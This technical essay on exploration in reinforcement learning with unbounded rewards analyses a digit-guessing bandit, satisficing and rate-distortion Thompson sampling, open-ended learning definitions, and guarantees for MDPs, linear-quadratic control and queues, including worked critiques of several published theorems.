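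The third theorem's proof concerns learners that exploit m times after each discovery and then explore until they find the next digit. It shows that some value of m is best for each horizon and converts that value into a probability. It does not compare these learners with one that explores first and exploits at the end, although the second theorem's proof uses such policies.

### The best plan for a known horizon

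The third theorem is false, as the last round shows. Exploring in that round loses x/4 on average, and the learner has no time left to use anything it finds. Any policy that explores with positive probability in the last round would therefore earn more by always exploiting in that round.

The best plan for the whole horizon follows by working backwards. All later rewards are proportional to x, so the learner only needs one number for each number of rounds left. Let v_n be the highest expected total it can earn in n rounds, divided by x. Then v_0 = 0 and

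v_n = max(1 + v_(n−1), −1/τ + (1 + (α − 1)/τ)·v_(n−1)).

The first expression is the value of exploiting now, and the second is the value of exploring now. With α = 2 and τ = 4, the second becomes −0.25 + 1.25·v_(n−1).

| Rounds left | Value of exploiting now | Value of exploring now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.75 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 7 | 7.25 |
| 8 | 8.25 | 8.81 |
| 20 | 92.9 | 114.7 |

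The learner should explore while at least seven rounds remain and exploit in the last five. With six rounds left, both choices are equally good. In general, exploring is better when v_(n−1) exceeds (τ + 1)/(α − 1), that is, when more than that many rounds will follow the current one. If each discovery raised the reward by only 10% (α = 1.1), the learner would exploit for about the last 50 rounds.

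With a horizon of 20 rounds, the learner explores for 14 rounds and exploits for six:

1. Exploring multiplies the expected value of x by 1.25^14, or about 22.7.
2. The expected cost of the exploration is 21.7. This is always 1 less than the expected value of x it produces, because each exploring round loses x/4 and also raises the expected value of x by x/4.
3. The last six rounds earn 6 × 22.7, or about 136.4, which leaves a total of 114.7.

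The best fixed probability of exploiting earns only about 29 over the same 20 rounds.

The plan is the same however lucky the learner is, so a learner that has found no digits after ten rounds should continue exploring for just as long as one that has found five. The plan is also deterministic. Over a fixed horizon, a randomised policy's expected total is an average of the expected totals of deterministic policies, so it cannot exceed the best of them.

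This plan maximises expected reward, which may not be the right goal for someone who has only one attempt or limited funds. Over 100 rounds, the learner expects to lose about 1.3 billion during 94 rounds of exploration, then earn about 7.7 billion in the last six, so it would need to be able to borrow a very large amount. The average depends heavily on a few lucky runs. After 94 rounds of exploration, a typical learner has found 23 or 24 digits, so x is between 8 and 17 million, while the expected value of x is about 1.3 billion.

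### The best fixed probability of exploiting

The conjecture about the best p concerns learners that randomise in the same way in every round. If such a learner exploits with probability p, its average reward per round is p − (1 − p)/τ times the expected value of x. Each round multiplies that expected value by

g = 1 + (α − 1)(1 − p)/τ.

Adding up T rounds gives an expected total of

(p − (1 − p)/τ)·(g^T − 1)/(g − 1).

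The total is positive only if p is greater than 1/(τ + 1), which is 0.2 when τ = 4. Above that threshold, exploiting less often makes x grow faster. Growth matters most at a long horizon, so the best p falls towards 0.2 as T grows. At exactly 0.2, however, the expected reward in every round is zero.

| T | Best p | Total with the best p | Total with p = 0.5 | Total with the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
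| 20 | 0.55 | 28.9 | 28.6 | 115 |
| 50 | 0.31 | 2,280 | 1,080 | 91,800 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 9.7 million | 391,000 | 6.4 billion |

The conjectured value of 0.5 is almost the best choice at 20 rounds, but by 100 rounds it yields only about a twenty-fifth as much as the best fixed probability.

The conjectured value comes from calculating the average profit per digit. Suppose the learner has just found a digit that raises its reward to x. It earns x for that discovery and another m·x by exploiting m times. It then makes τ − 1 wrong guesses on average before finding the next digit, losing (α + 1)·x in total. It breaks even if m = α, so the paper's conjecture is that the best m approaches α.

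This calculation weights every run equally, but runs in which the learner finds digits quickly contribute most of the expected total because their rewards are by far the largest. Those runs also have few wrong guesses. With α = 2, a learner that exploits only once after each discovery therefore has a positive expected total at long horizons, although the calculation predicts a loss. Its total grows by about 17.5% per round, compared with 13.7% for a learner that exploits twice, so the best m is not 2, even among the policies that the proof considers.

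The conversion from m to a probability is also inconsistent. To get 0.5 from m = 2, Arumugam and colleagues use the formula (m + 1)/(m + τ), which counts the successful guess as exploiting. But they define a guess the learner has not made before as exploring, so the share of exploiting rounds should be m/(m + τ), or 1/3. The proof of the third theorem uses another formula, m/(m + 1), which gives 2/3. Even if two policies have the same average number of exploiting rounds, they need not be equally good, because their expected totals also depend on how those rounds are spread over time.

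### Without a fixed horizon, no policy is optimal

The best plan for a known horizon does not work when play never ends, because the learner would explore forever while waiting for the last six rounds. No policy is overtaking optimal in this problem. The proof shows that any policy that does at least as well as simple exploitation must explore too little to do at least as well as another policy that explores more.

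For a given policy, let X_t be the expected value of x after t rounds. In the first T rounds, let E be the expected sum of x over rounds when the learner exploits, and F the expected sum over rounds when it explores. The learner's expected total reward is E − F/4, and X_T = 1 + F/4.

1. An overtaking-optimal policy must not fall behind a learner that plays the empty sequence forever and earns 1 per round. Its expected total must therefore be positive from some round onwards, so E is greater than F/4.
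2. This means that F is less than 80% of E + F. The sum E + F equals X_0 + X_1 + … + X_(T−1), so X_T is less than 1 + 0.2·(X_0 + … + X_(T−1)). In the long run, X can therefore grow by a factor of at most 1.2 per round on average. The expected total reward is at most E + F, so it too can grow no faster than a constant times 1.2^T.
3. A rival explores in every round except for rare pauses, in which it exploits six times in a row. The pauses might start at rounds 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on. Outside the pauses, the rival's expected x grows by a factor of 1.25 per round.
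4. By the start of a pause, the rival's exploration has cost less than its current expected x. The pause earns six times that amount, so when it ends, the rival's total is more than five times its expected x.
5. Since pauses are rare, the rival's expected x at those moments is far above any constant times 1.2^T. The rival is therefore ahead at the end of every sufficiently late pause, by an ever larger amount.

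The rival is not optimal either, because between pauses its total falls far below zero, and below the total of the learner that only plays the empty sequence. The same argument works for all values of α and τ above 1, with growth factors of 1 + (α − 1)/(τ + 1) and 1 + (α − 1)/τ in place of 1.2 and 1.25.

It is therefore true, as Theorems 1 and 2 state, that two kinds of learner are not overtaking optimal. But no learner is overtaking optimal, including one that randomises in every round and one that follows a fixed schedule, so the theorems cannot show that randomising is better than following a schedule.

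It is also impossible here to guarantee a fixed share of the best possible total at every long horizon, although the undiscounted wage example allows it. The best total for a known horizon T grows like 1.25^T. A policy that always had, say, 1% of it would have a positive total from the start, and step 2 limits the growth of such policies to 1.2^T. Its share of the best total would therefore shrink by about 4% per round on average and eventually fall below 1%. The advantage of knowing when play will end thus grows with the horizon.

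### How discounting changes the answer

Discounting can make it best never to explore at all. With a discount factor of γ, exploiting forever is worth x/(1 − γ). Exploring once and then exploiting forever is worth more only if

γ(α − 1)/(1 − γ) > τ + 1.

With α = 2 and τ = 4, this requires γ to be above 5/6 (about 0.833). Below this threshold, the best policy is to play the empty sequence in every round, even though rewards are unbounded. Above it, exploring for longer before exploiting always increases the discounted total, so there is again no optimal policy. The proof is similar to the undiscounted one, but both growth factors are multiplied by γ and the pauses are long enough for the rival policy to make up its losses.

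A discount factor can also represent a constant chance that play ends after each round. The learner should then explore only if this chance is below 1/6. Even with unlimited rewards, exploration is therefore justified only if the learner expects to play long enough to benefit from what it finds.

Arumugam and colleagues impose a stricter condition, that τ is less than γ(α − 1)/(2(1 − γ)). This is sufficient for the second theorem, because 2τ is greater than τ + 1 when τ is above 1, but it is not necessary. With α = 2 and τ = 4, it requires γ to be above 8/9, or about 0.889. The paper nevertheless states the 0.5 version of its conjecture for every γ of at least 0.85. This violates the condition at γ = 0.85, where τ must be below about 2.83. The error matters little, since 0.85 is above the true threshold of 5/6 and the conjecture is about undiscounted totals anyway.

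No correction or revised version seems to have appeared. Wanqiao Xu's online publication list, *Reinforcement Learning*, has entries up to 2026 but gives only the 2024 version of the paper. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, describe the 2024 paper as closely related prior work. Van Roy is an author of both papers, but the later one does not rely on the three theorems or discuss any errors in them.

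### Exploring forever without randomising

With no fixed horizon and little or no discounting, a learner should keep both exploring and exploiting. If it stops exploring for good, it will eventually have earned less than if it had explored for longer first, and if it never exploits, it only accumulates losses. It can choose between the two at random or follow a fixed schedule, such as exploring in odd-numbered rounds and exploiting in even-numbered ones.

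Randomising is necessary only for a learner whose choice depends solely on which digits it has found and ruled out. If such a learner doesn't randomise, it either explores forever or stops for good the first time it exploits, because exploiting leaves its knowledge unchanged and so it makes the same choice in every later round. But the paper defines a policy as a rule that can use the entire history of actions and rewards, which includes the number of rounds played. A learner needs only that number to follow a schedule.

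A schedule can also earn more than a fixed probability. Suppose the learner repeats a cycle of three exploring rounds and one exploiting round. Each cycle multiplies the expected value of x by 1.25³, or about 1.95. Over 20 rounds, the expected total is 28.8, almost the same as with the best fixed probability. Over 100 rounds, it is about 19.5 million, twice as much as with the best fixed probability. The learner also doesn't need to know the horizon to follow this schedule.

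This schedule also avoids the enormous negative totals of the best finite-horizon plan. After the first 16 rounds, its expected running total is positive no matter when play ends. The total grows by about 18% per round, close to the 20% limit for policies with this property. Exploring for four rounds per cycle instead of three would raise the growth rate to 19.5%, but the expected running total would fall below zero towards the end of each exploring phase.

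## Setting intermediate targets when there is always more to learn

A learner in the digit-guessing problem looks only for the next digit of the hidden sequence. That digit is enough to raise its reward, and finding the whole sequence would take unlimited information. Researchers use the term learning target for limited information like this that a learner seeks in place of the best action. According to *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), a good target takes a modest amount of information to learn but still leads to an effective policy.

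Thompson sampling always aims at the best action. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) shows that this can work badly when there are many actions. Suppose each action has a noiseless reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If there are infinitely many actions, at least one of Thompson sampling's random draws for the untried actions is always higher than the best reward found so far. The learner therefore never repeats an action, and its average reward stays at 0.5 per round.

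No other method could find the best of K actions in far fewer than K rounds either. Identifying it takes log K nats of information, which grows without limit as K increases. (A nat is about 1.44 bits, and a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.) But identifying the first action with a reward of at least 0.95 takes only about 4 nats on average, even if there are infinitely many actions, because one of the first few dozen usually qualifies.

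### Settling for a good-enough action

Russo and Van Roy's remedy is satisficing Thompson sampling, which aims at the first action whose mean is within a tolerance D of the highest possible mean, R*. In each round, the learner does the following:

1. It draws a plausible mean for every action it has already tried.
2. It goes through these actions in the order in which it first tried them, and plays the first one whose draw is at least R* − D.
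3. If no draw is high enough, it tries a new action.

In the noiseless example with a discount factor of 0.99, Thompson sampling loses 50 in total compared with earning 1 in every round. Satisficing with a tolerance of 0.1 loses at most 10. With a discount factor of 0.9999, Thompson sampling loses 5,000, while satisficing with a tolerance of 0.01 loses at most 100.

Satisficing Thompson sampling also works well when actions have known features. In one of Russo and Van Roy's simulations, each of 400 adverts had two known features and an effect of its own. Over 50 rounds, satisficing Thompson sampling earned an average of 1.21 per round when it used the features and 0.79 when it ignored them. Ordinary Thompson sampling, which used the features but kept looking for the best advert, earned 0.67.

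The theory is less complete for noisy rewards. With a uniform reservoir, the general bound gives regret of order T^(2/3), although other methods achieve √T. In simulations, satisficing Thompson sampling also appears to achieve √T, but Russo and Van Roy leave the proof open.

If mean rewards have no upper limit, R* is infinite and no action comes within any finite tolerance of it. The learner could instead use a fixed threshold S, as in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026), and count only how far its mean reward falls below S. If some action meets the threshold and rewards do not change over time, the total shortfall can stay below a constant however long the learner runs. However, the learner has no reason to improve further once it reaches S. In the digit-guessing problem, where each digit doubles the reward, a learner with S = 1,000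 would stop after finding ten digits.

### Letting the learner compute its own target

The first good-enough action is a convenient target, but another target may take less information to learn and cost no more reward. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, let the learner work out a new target in every round from its current beliefs. They borrow the method from rate-distortion theory, which studies how far a signal can be compressed if some error is acceptable. A target here is a rule that assigns an action, possibly at random, to each environment the learner considers possible. The learner chooses the rule that minimises

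information needed + β·(expected squared shortfall from the best action),

where the user sets β. A large β makes the learner insist on the best action, as in Thompson sampling. With β near 0, it chooses almost at random.

Suppose action B always gives a reward of 0.9, while one of A and C gives 1 and the other gives 0, with A and C equally likely to be the better one. Targeting the best action requires one bit of information, or 0.69 nats. Targeting B requires none but has a squared shortfall of 0.01. The target is therefore B if β is below about 69 and the best action if β is above that.

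This example also shows a weakness in the formula, which measures how much information a target needs but not how much reward the learner must give up to get it. A single trial of A would reveal which action is best. The trial loses 0.4 on average and then gains 0.1 in every later round, so it is worthwhile if more than five rounds remain. For this reason, a learner with β = 50 never makes the trial, however many rounds remain. Russo and Van Roy point out that learning differs in this way from communication, where every bit is equally hard to send. Their regret bounds therefore include an information ratio, the squared expected shortfall in a round divided by the information gained in it.

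In practice, Arumugam and Van Roy's learner draws 64 plausible environments from its beliefs and computes the target for them with the standard Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It then picks one at random and plays the target action for it. In tests with 50 and 250 actions, the learner found the best action sooner than Thompson sampling for some values of β, but smaller values left it with a worse action. *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (2021) compares the computed targets with the first good-enough action in bandits with 50 actions, and finds that the computed targets give a substantially better trade-off between information and performance.

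In a closely related method, rate-distortion Thompson sampling, the user sets a limit D on the expected squared shortfall instead of choosing β. Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, prove that its regret, averaged over the prior, is at most

√(½·K·T·R(D)) + T·√D,

where R(D) is the least information that a target within the limit requires. The bound assumes mean rewards between 0 and 1. It still contains the number of actions K, so it gives no guarantee for infinitely many unrelated actions. Any fixed D above 0 also adds a term that is linear in T. That term reflects a real risk, since in the paper's own tests with ten actions, every β up to 100 led to linear regret.

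### The two-digit simulation

In a 2024 paper on the digit-guessing problem, Arumugam and colleagues suggest that learning targets are essential for a practical agent and support this with a small simulation. The learner has 100 actions, numbered 0 to 99, and must find the first two digits of π. Thompson sampling needs at most 90 rounds, and rate-distortion Thompson sampling needs at most 20.

The paper describes all 100 actions as two-digit sequences, but the results make more sense if 0 to 9 are one-digit guesses. Thompson sampling tries only actions that might be the best, so it goes through the 90 two-digit numbers. The other learner works in stages, finding the first digit in at most ten guesses and the second in at most ten more. If every action had two digits, no guess could test the first digit alone, and working in stages would not reduce the number of guesses.

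The simulation shows that a learner can save many rounds by aiming at partial answers first, if the environment rewards them separately. The saving grows quickly with the length of the sequence. For six digits, the same arithmetic gives 60 rounds for a learner that aims at partial answers first and 900,000 for one that aims only at the full sequence.

A bounded problem with 100 actions cannot show whether a learner should explore forever, because neither learner has anything left to find after the second digit. The simulation also does not show that a learner would discover the right order of targets by itself, since the designers adjusted the tolerance in each round to make it take the digits in order. The method could not run on the full problem, because rewards there have no upper limit and every target falls infinitely far short of the best.

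### The bit-equivalent

Zhu and Van Roy avoid the missing benchmark by asking how much information a given level of reward requires. They define the bit-equivalent of an expected reward ρ as

B(ρ) = the smallest possible I(θ; A) among all choices of action A with expected reward of at least ρ.

Here θ stands for everything unknown about the environment. The choice A may depend on θ, as if an adviser who knew the environment had made it. The mutual information I(θ; A) measures how much the adviser's choice reveals about θ on average. In the example with actions A, B and C, the bit-equivalent of an expected reward of 0.9 is 0, and that of a reward of 1 is 0.69 nats.

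Zhu and Van Roy assess a learner by taking the bit-equivalent of its expected reward in each round and averaging over the first T rounds. They call an environment open-ended if some learner's average grows at least in proportion to T, which means the learner keeps acquiring useful information at a steady rate. The definition covers only bandits, and they leave problems with changing states to future work.

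The standard bandit models all fail this test:

| Bandit | Limit on the average bit-equivalent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| K actions | log K | Naming one of K actions takes no more |
| Linear, d features, Gaussian noise | Order d·log T | T noisy rewards reveal no more about θ |
| Gaussian process, standard kernels | Grows more slowly than T | T noisy rewards reveal no more about θ |
| Infinitely many independent actions | log T | Naming the best of T actions takes no more |

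The argument for independent actions relies on untried actions being interchangeable, so we can number them in the order the learner tries them. In T rounds, the learner tries at most T actions. An adviser who always named the best of the first T would earn at least as much as the learner in every round, and naming one of T actions takes at most log T nats, or 13.8 nats for T = 1,000,000. The limit holds even without noise, when a single trial reveals a real number exactly and so provides infinitely many nats, because most of that information does not help the learner choose a better action.

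This limit applies to every reservoir, including the Pareto reservoir, where a learner should spend a fixed share of its rounds on new actions no matter how long the horizon is. Exploration can therefore remain worthwhile even in cases that are "not open-ended."

The digit-guessing problem is a more striking case. Suppose an adviser names 20 correct digits with probability 1/100,000 and otherwise chooses the empty sequence. With α = 2 and τ = 4, the expected reward is about 11.5, but the choice reveals only 0.0005 nats on average. By naming more digits more rarely, the adviser can reach any expected reward while revealing as little information as we like. Every reward level then has a bit-equivalent of 0, so the problem is not open-ended by this definition, even though a learner with no fixed horizon does best to keep exploring.

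### The insatiable linear bandit

Zhu and Van Roy construct an open-ended environment called the insatiable linear bandit. It has infinitely many coefficients, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, so most are negative. An action switches on any finite number of coefficients, and the reward is their sum plus Gaussian noise.

Each coefficient is positive with probability 0.159. A learner that knows the sign of a coefficient would switch it on only if it is positive, which adds 0.083 to the expected reward. The sign carries 0.44 nats of information. An expected reward of 10 therefore requires knowing the signs of 121 coefficients, or about 53 nats.

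That is an upper limit, since the learner may not need all the signs. Zhu and Van Roy prove that an expected reward of ρ requires at least 2ρ nats, or 20 nats for a reward of 10. An adviser can come arbitrarily close to this minimum by drawing on a vast number of coefficients, switching on very few of them and strongly favouring the large ones. (If the chance of switching on a coefficient θ is proportional to e^(2θ), the coefficients switched on have an average value of 1 and require an average of 2 nats each.) The information needed is thus exactly proportional to the reward, so rare, enormous rewards cannot reduce the information needed per unit of reward as they do in the digit-guessing problem.

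**Ordinary Thompson sampling** does not produce a valid action here. The learner has tried only finitely many coefficients, and its draw for each untried one is positive with probability 0.159, so it would have to switch on infinitely many. Restricting it to the first M coefficients makes the action valid but leads to large losses. With M = 1,000, the learner switches on about 159 untested coefficients in the first round, each worth −1 on average.

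A fixed limit M on the number of coefficients works for a while. With M = 100, a good algorithm eventually learns nearly all the useful coefficients and earns about 8.3 per round, but then it cannot improve further. Its bit-equivalent cannot exceed M·log 2, or about 69 nats.

**A growing limit** avoids both problems. In truncated Thompson sampling, the learner divides play into phases of 1, 2, 4, 8, … rounds. In a phase of n rounds, it runs Thompson sampling on only the first a·n coefficients (always at least one), where a is a small constant. Each phase therefore has its own learning target, at least as large as the previous one.

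The constant a must be small for the reward gained to exceed the reward lost to learning. The best combination yields about 0.083·a·n per round, or 0.083·a·n² over the phase. In the proof, the reward lost to learning in a long phase is at most of order a²·n², apart from a factor that grows slowly as a shrinks. For small enough a, the total reward grows like T², and since each unit of reward represents at least 2 nats, the average bit-equivalent grows at least like T. A faster rate is impossible because no learner's expected reward after t rounds can exceed t.

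### What a linear rate leaves out

The user has to choose the schedule, and the one in the proof is extremely slow. The largest value of a that the proof allows is about 0.00005, which adds roughly one coefficient for every 18,000 rounds. The learner considers a single coefficient for the first 65,535 rounds. By round 1,000,000 it considers 28, and even the best combination of those earns only 2.3 per round on average.

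A much simpler rule does far better. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1. In odd-numbered rounds, the learner switches on one new coefficient by itself. It keeps the coefficient if the reward exceeds 1, because its best estimate of the coefficient is then positive. In even-numbered rounds, it switches on everything it has kept. By round 1,000, it has tested 500 coefficients and kept about 39, and it earns about 12.6 per even-numbered round. By round 1,000,000, it earns about 12,600 per even-numbered round. Its expected running total becomes positive after about 160 rounds.

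Both learners achieve open-ended learning, since the definition only requires linear growth. Zhu and Van Roy's theorem therefore shows that a growing target can sustain progress, but it is not a regret bound and doesn't show how much reward a particular schedule wastes. Zhu and Van Roy acknowledge that methods relying on a prescribed schedule may be fragile in practice.

### Open-ended learning with bounded rewards

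Zhu and Van Roy also give a variant, the insatiable logistic bandit, whose mean rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the coefficients that are switched on add up to x, the mean reward is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). An expected reward of 0.99 requires at least 7.8 nats of information, and 0.999 requires at least 12.4. Each further 9 raises this minimum by 4.6 nats, so the information required grows without limit as the expected reward approaches 1.

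A learner can acquire it at a steady rate by testing one new coefficient per round and keeping the positive ones, so the environment is open-ended. The published proof assumes noiseless rewards, but Zhu and Van Roy state that random success-or-failure rewards add no technical difficulty.

Unbounded rewards are thus neither necessary nor sufficient for an environment to be open-ended, and they don't determine whether exploration stays worthwhile. With a uniform reservoir, a learner that neither discounts nor knows the horizon must keep trying new actions even though rewards are bounded. If the learner already knows that each action k gives a reward of exactly k, it has nothing to explore, although rewards have no upper limit.

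The logistic variant also shows that a learner may gain little by continuing to explore an open-ended environment. Once the learner has tested n coefficients, switching on the ones it has kept gives an expected reward within 0.943^n of 1. If it stopped exploring after 200 coefficients, it would lose at most 8.5 in total over the next 1,000,000 rounds.

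## Extending the guarantees from bandits to sequential decisions

A poor action in a bandit lowers the learner's reward in only one round, but in an MDP it can also leave the learner in a worse state. If some states have arbitrarily low reward, exploration can make the system unstable, and regret can grow faster than T.

For sequential decisions, a useful guarantee needs an assumption that limits the state as well as the noise. Suppose a learner chooses between two servers for a queue and receives a reward of −1 per waiting job in each round. In each round, the queue grows by one job with probability 0.4 and shrinks by one with probability 0.5 under the fast server or 0.3 under the slow one. Trying the slow server for 1,000 rounds adds about 100 jobs, which the fast server then takes about 1,000 rounds to clear. The extra waiting reduces total reward by about 100,000, or by about 400,000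 if the trial lasts 2,000 rounds. A learner that never switched to the fast server would have regret of order T².

### Planning with known dynamics

Unbounded rewards cause difficulties even if the agent knows the dynamics and has nothing to explore. The value V(s) of a state is the highest expected discounted reward the agent can earn from it, and it satisfies the Bellman equation

V(s) = max over actions a of { r(s, a) + γ·E[V(s′)] },

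where s′ is the next state. Value iteration starts from a guess for V and repeatedly inserts it into the right-hand side. If rewards are bounded, each repetition multiplies the largest error by at most γ. If they are unbounded, the largest error over all states may be infinite, so this argument proves nothing.

*Discrete Dynamic Programming with Unbounded Rewards* (Harrison, 1972) gives an early remedy, which is to limit how fast rewards can rise. Its main condition is that the expected next reward exceeds the current one by at most some constant b. If the current reward is r, the expected discounted total is then at most r/(1 − γ) + bγ/(1 − γ)². The queue satisfies this condition because its length changes by at most one job per round. The earlier wage example, with raises of 1, violates it because a round of training pays nothing and the next round of work may pay any amount.

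*Semi-Markov Decision Processes with Unbounded Rewards* (Lippman, 1973) lets rewards grow polynomially with the state but limits the number of new arrivals per step. Lippman's 1975 sequel, *On Dynamic Programming with Unbounded Rewards*, allows a jump to any state if a weighted moment of the next state is bounded. Lippman's conditions guarantee that the error shrinks over several iterations taken together. *A Note on Dynamic Programming with Unbounded Rewards* (Van Nunen and Wessels, 1978) gives weaker conditions under which the error shrinks at every iteration.

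The modern form of the idea measures errors relative to a weight w(s) ≥ 1 that grows with the state. An error of 50 matters less in a state with weight 100 than in one with weight 1. Suppose rewards are at most a constant times w(s) in size, and after every action

E[w(s′)] ≤ λ·w(s), with γλ < 1.

If two guesses for V differ by at most c·w(s) in every state s, then after one iteration they differ by at most γ·c·E[w(s′)] ≤ γλ·c·w(s). Each iteration therefore shrinks the weighted error to at most γλ times its previous size, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains. *Unbounded Markov Dynamic Programming with Weighted Supremum Norm Perov Contractions* (2023) gets the same kind of result by dividing the value function by the weight, which shows that only the ratio w(s′)/w(s) needs controlling.

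With γ = 0.9, the two versions of the wage example fall on either side of the condition:

- **Raises of 1:** the weight "wage + 20" rises by at most 5% per round, and 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945, so the condition holds.
- **Raises of 20%:** any weight that keeps up with the wage must also grow by 20% per round in the long run, and 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so the condition fails. Value iteration shows this clearly, because its estimates grow by 8% per iteration instead of settling.

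The condition must hold for every action, including bad ones, so it can fail even when a best policy exists. In the digit-guessing problem with α = 2 and τ = 4, exploring multiplies the expected reward level by 1.25, so the condition requires γ < 0.8. For γ between 0.8 and 5/6, the best policy is never to explore, and its value is finite.

*Unbounded Dynamic Programming via the Q-Transform* (2020) points out that rewards without a lower limit are harder to handle. If the reward is the logarithm of consumption, even a rich agent gets a very negative reward when it consumes almost nothing, so no weight that depends only on wealth can bound the reward for every action. The paper transforms the problem into a bounded one.

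### Heavy-tailed losses with finitely many states

With finitely many states and a reset after every episode, the state cannot grow without bound, but single losses can still be extreme. *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* replaces the reward bound with the moment condition E|ℓ|^(1+ε) ≤ u for the loss ℓ of every action in every state. This condition also bounds every mean loss by u^(1/(1+ε)).

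If the learner knows the transition probabilities, its regret over T episodes grows at the same rates as in a heavy-tailed bandit, T^(1/(1+ε)) in the worst case and log T on a fixed problem. If the transitions are unknown, the worst-case bound gains a term of order √T, and the bound on a fixed problem grows from log T to log² T. The log² T bound was the first of its kind for a fixed problem with unknown transitions.

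The paper credits Zhuang and Sui (2021) with a lower bound of order √T + T^(1/(1+ε)). The second term is always at least as large as the first. With ε = 0.5 and T = 1,000,000, the first term is 1,000 and the second is 10,000, so most of the unavoidable regret comes from the heavy tails rather than from learning the transitions. All these upper bounds contain an unspecified polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps per episode, so they cannot be used to predict regret at a given horizon.

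The learner sees a loss only if it visits the corresponding state and takes the corresponding action. To correct for this, it divides each observed loss by the probability x of that visit. A loss of 50 in a pair with x = 0.01 would therefore count as 5,000. To keep such estimates under control, the algorithm counts a loss in episode t as zero if it exceeds

C·(u·t·x)^(1/(1+ε)),

and adds a bonus to make up for the bias. The threshold is lower for rarely visited pairs, whose losses receive the largest multipliers.

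This rule can also be used to check u and ε. If they are correct, then by Markov's inequality the chance of visiting a given pair and discarding its loss in episode t is at most 1/(C^(1+ε)·t). With C = 1, the learner should discard, on average, at most about 15 losses per pair in 1,000,000 episodes. A much larger number means that u is too low or ε too high. As in bandits, however, this check cannot detect rare losses that have not yet occurred.

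For unknown transitions, the paper also assumes that E[ℓ·1{|ℓ| ≤ M}] ≥ 0 for every M. Non-negative losses satisfy this condition. A sufficiently positive mean does not guarantee it in general, contrary to the paper's claim. For example, a loss that is −1 or 100 with equal probability has a mean of 49.5 but violates the condition at M = 1.

When there are too many states for a table, the learner can assume that rewards and transitions are linear in known features. As in linear bandits, one extreme reward can then distort many estimates at once. *Tackling Heavy-Tailed Rewards in Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2023) uses adaptive Huber regression, which penalises errors quadratically up to a threshold and linearly beyond it. With a threshold of 5, a reward that differs from its prediction by 100 has no more influence on the estimate than one that differs by 5. The paper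 describes its regret bounds as minimax optimal, but later improvements for heavy-tailed linear bandits suggest that the bounds' dependence on the number of features should be rechecked.

### Linear systems with quadratic costs

In linear-quadratic control, states, actions and costs can all be arbitrarily large, yet regret of order √T is possible. The simplest case has one state variable x and one control input u:

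x′ = a·x + b·u + noise, with a cost of x² + u² per round.

The best policy has the form u = −kx. It turns the system into x′ = (a − bk)·x + noise, which is stable if |a − bk| < 1. For a = 1.2, b = 1 and noise with variance 1, the best k is about 0.79, and the average cost is about 1.95 per round.

The cost of a single round has no limit, but a large cost comes with a fall in expected future costs. Let V(x) = 1.95x². At x = 10, V is 195, and on average the round costs 163 and V falls to about 34. In every state, the expected cost plus the expected new V equals the old V plus 1.95, and this equation replaces the assumption that rewards are bounded. Over many rounds the changes in V largely cancel, leaving an average cost of 1.95.

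The √T rate follows from two facts:

1. **Small errors in k are cheap.** An error of 0.1 raises the average cost by about 0.03, and an error of 0.2 raises it by about 0.12. Doubling the error roughly quadruples its cost.
2. **The learner must add noise to its actions.** If it always plays u = −kx, it can estimate only a − bk, and many pairs (a, b) fit the same data.

Suppose the added noise has variance s². The noise adds about s² to the regret per round, or s²T in total. After t rounds, the squared error in k is about 1/(s²t), and these errors add about (log T)/s² to the regret in total. Up to logarithms, the two totals are equal when s² is about 1/√T, and regret is then of order √T.

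For d_x state variables and d_u inputs, Muehlebach, He and Jordan (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, obtain regret of order

√((d_x² + d_x·d_u)·d_u·T),

up to logarithms, and note that this recovers earlier results by Simchowitz and Foster (2020) and others. With four state variables, two inputs and T = 1,000,000, the expression is about 6,900.

The calculation does not hold if the learner's k fails to stabilise the system. With k = 0.1, a − bk = 1.1, and the state grows by 10% per round. After 100 rounds its mean square is about 900 million. This is easy to see in a run because the logarithm of the state's size rises in a straight line. The learner therefore needs a stabilising k from the start, or a way to find one before the state becomes too large.

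### Queues and other countable state spaces

A queue has infinitely many states even if the learner has only two actions. The usual substitute for a reward bound is a Lyapunov condition. A Lyapunov function V assigns each state a non-negative number, and the condition requires V to fall on average whenever the state is large.

For the queue with the fast server, take V(n) = n², where n is the number of jobs. With at least one job in the queue, the expected change in V is

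0.4·(2n + 1) + 0.5·(−2n + 1) = 0.9 − 0.2n,

which is negative from five jobs on. Since V cannot fall below zero, the long-run average queue length is at most 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. (The exact value is 4.) The condition thus limits the average cost although single costs have no limit. With the slow server, the expected change is 0.7 + 0.2n, which is always positive.

*Bayesian Learning of Optimal Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Adler and Subramanian, 2023) gives a learning guarantee for Thompson sampling in queueing systems whose costs grow polynomially with queue length. The learner samples system parameters from its posterior and follows the best policy for them for a while. It then waits for all queues to empty before sampling again, so that no new policy starts with a very long queue.

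With d queues, A actions and at most h arrivals per round, the regret over T rounds, averaged over the prior, is of order d·h^d·√(AT), up to logarithmic factors. The proof can treat the infinite state space almost like a finite one because very long queues are extremely rare. In the example with the fast server, the longest queue in 1,000,000 rounds is typically about 45 jobs, and this maximum grows only like log T.

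The main assumption, a strong one, is that for any two parameter values the learner considers possible, the best policy for one also stabilises the system described by the other, with the same constants throughout. The learner may therefore choose a worse policy but never an unstable one, so the assumption rules out the slow-server mistake. Adler and Subramanian warn that without stability, an optimal policy may not exist and the expected time to recover from a bad state can be infinite.

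The learner must also be able to compute the best policy for any parameters. In one of the paper's two examples, a dispatcher sends each job to one of two queues. Nobody knows the best policy for this problem in general, so the comparator is the best of a standard family of rules that compare weighted queue lengths.

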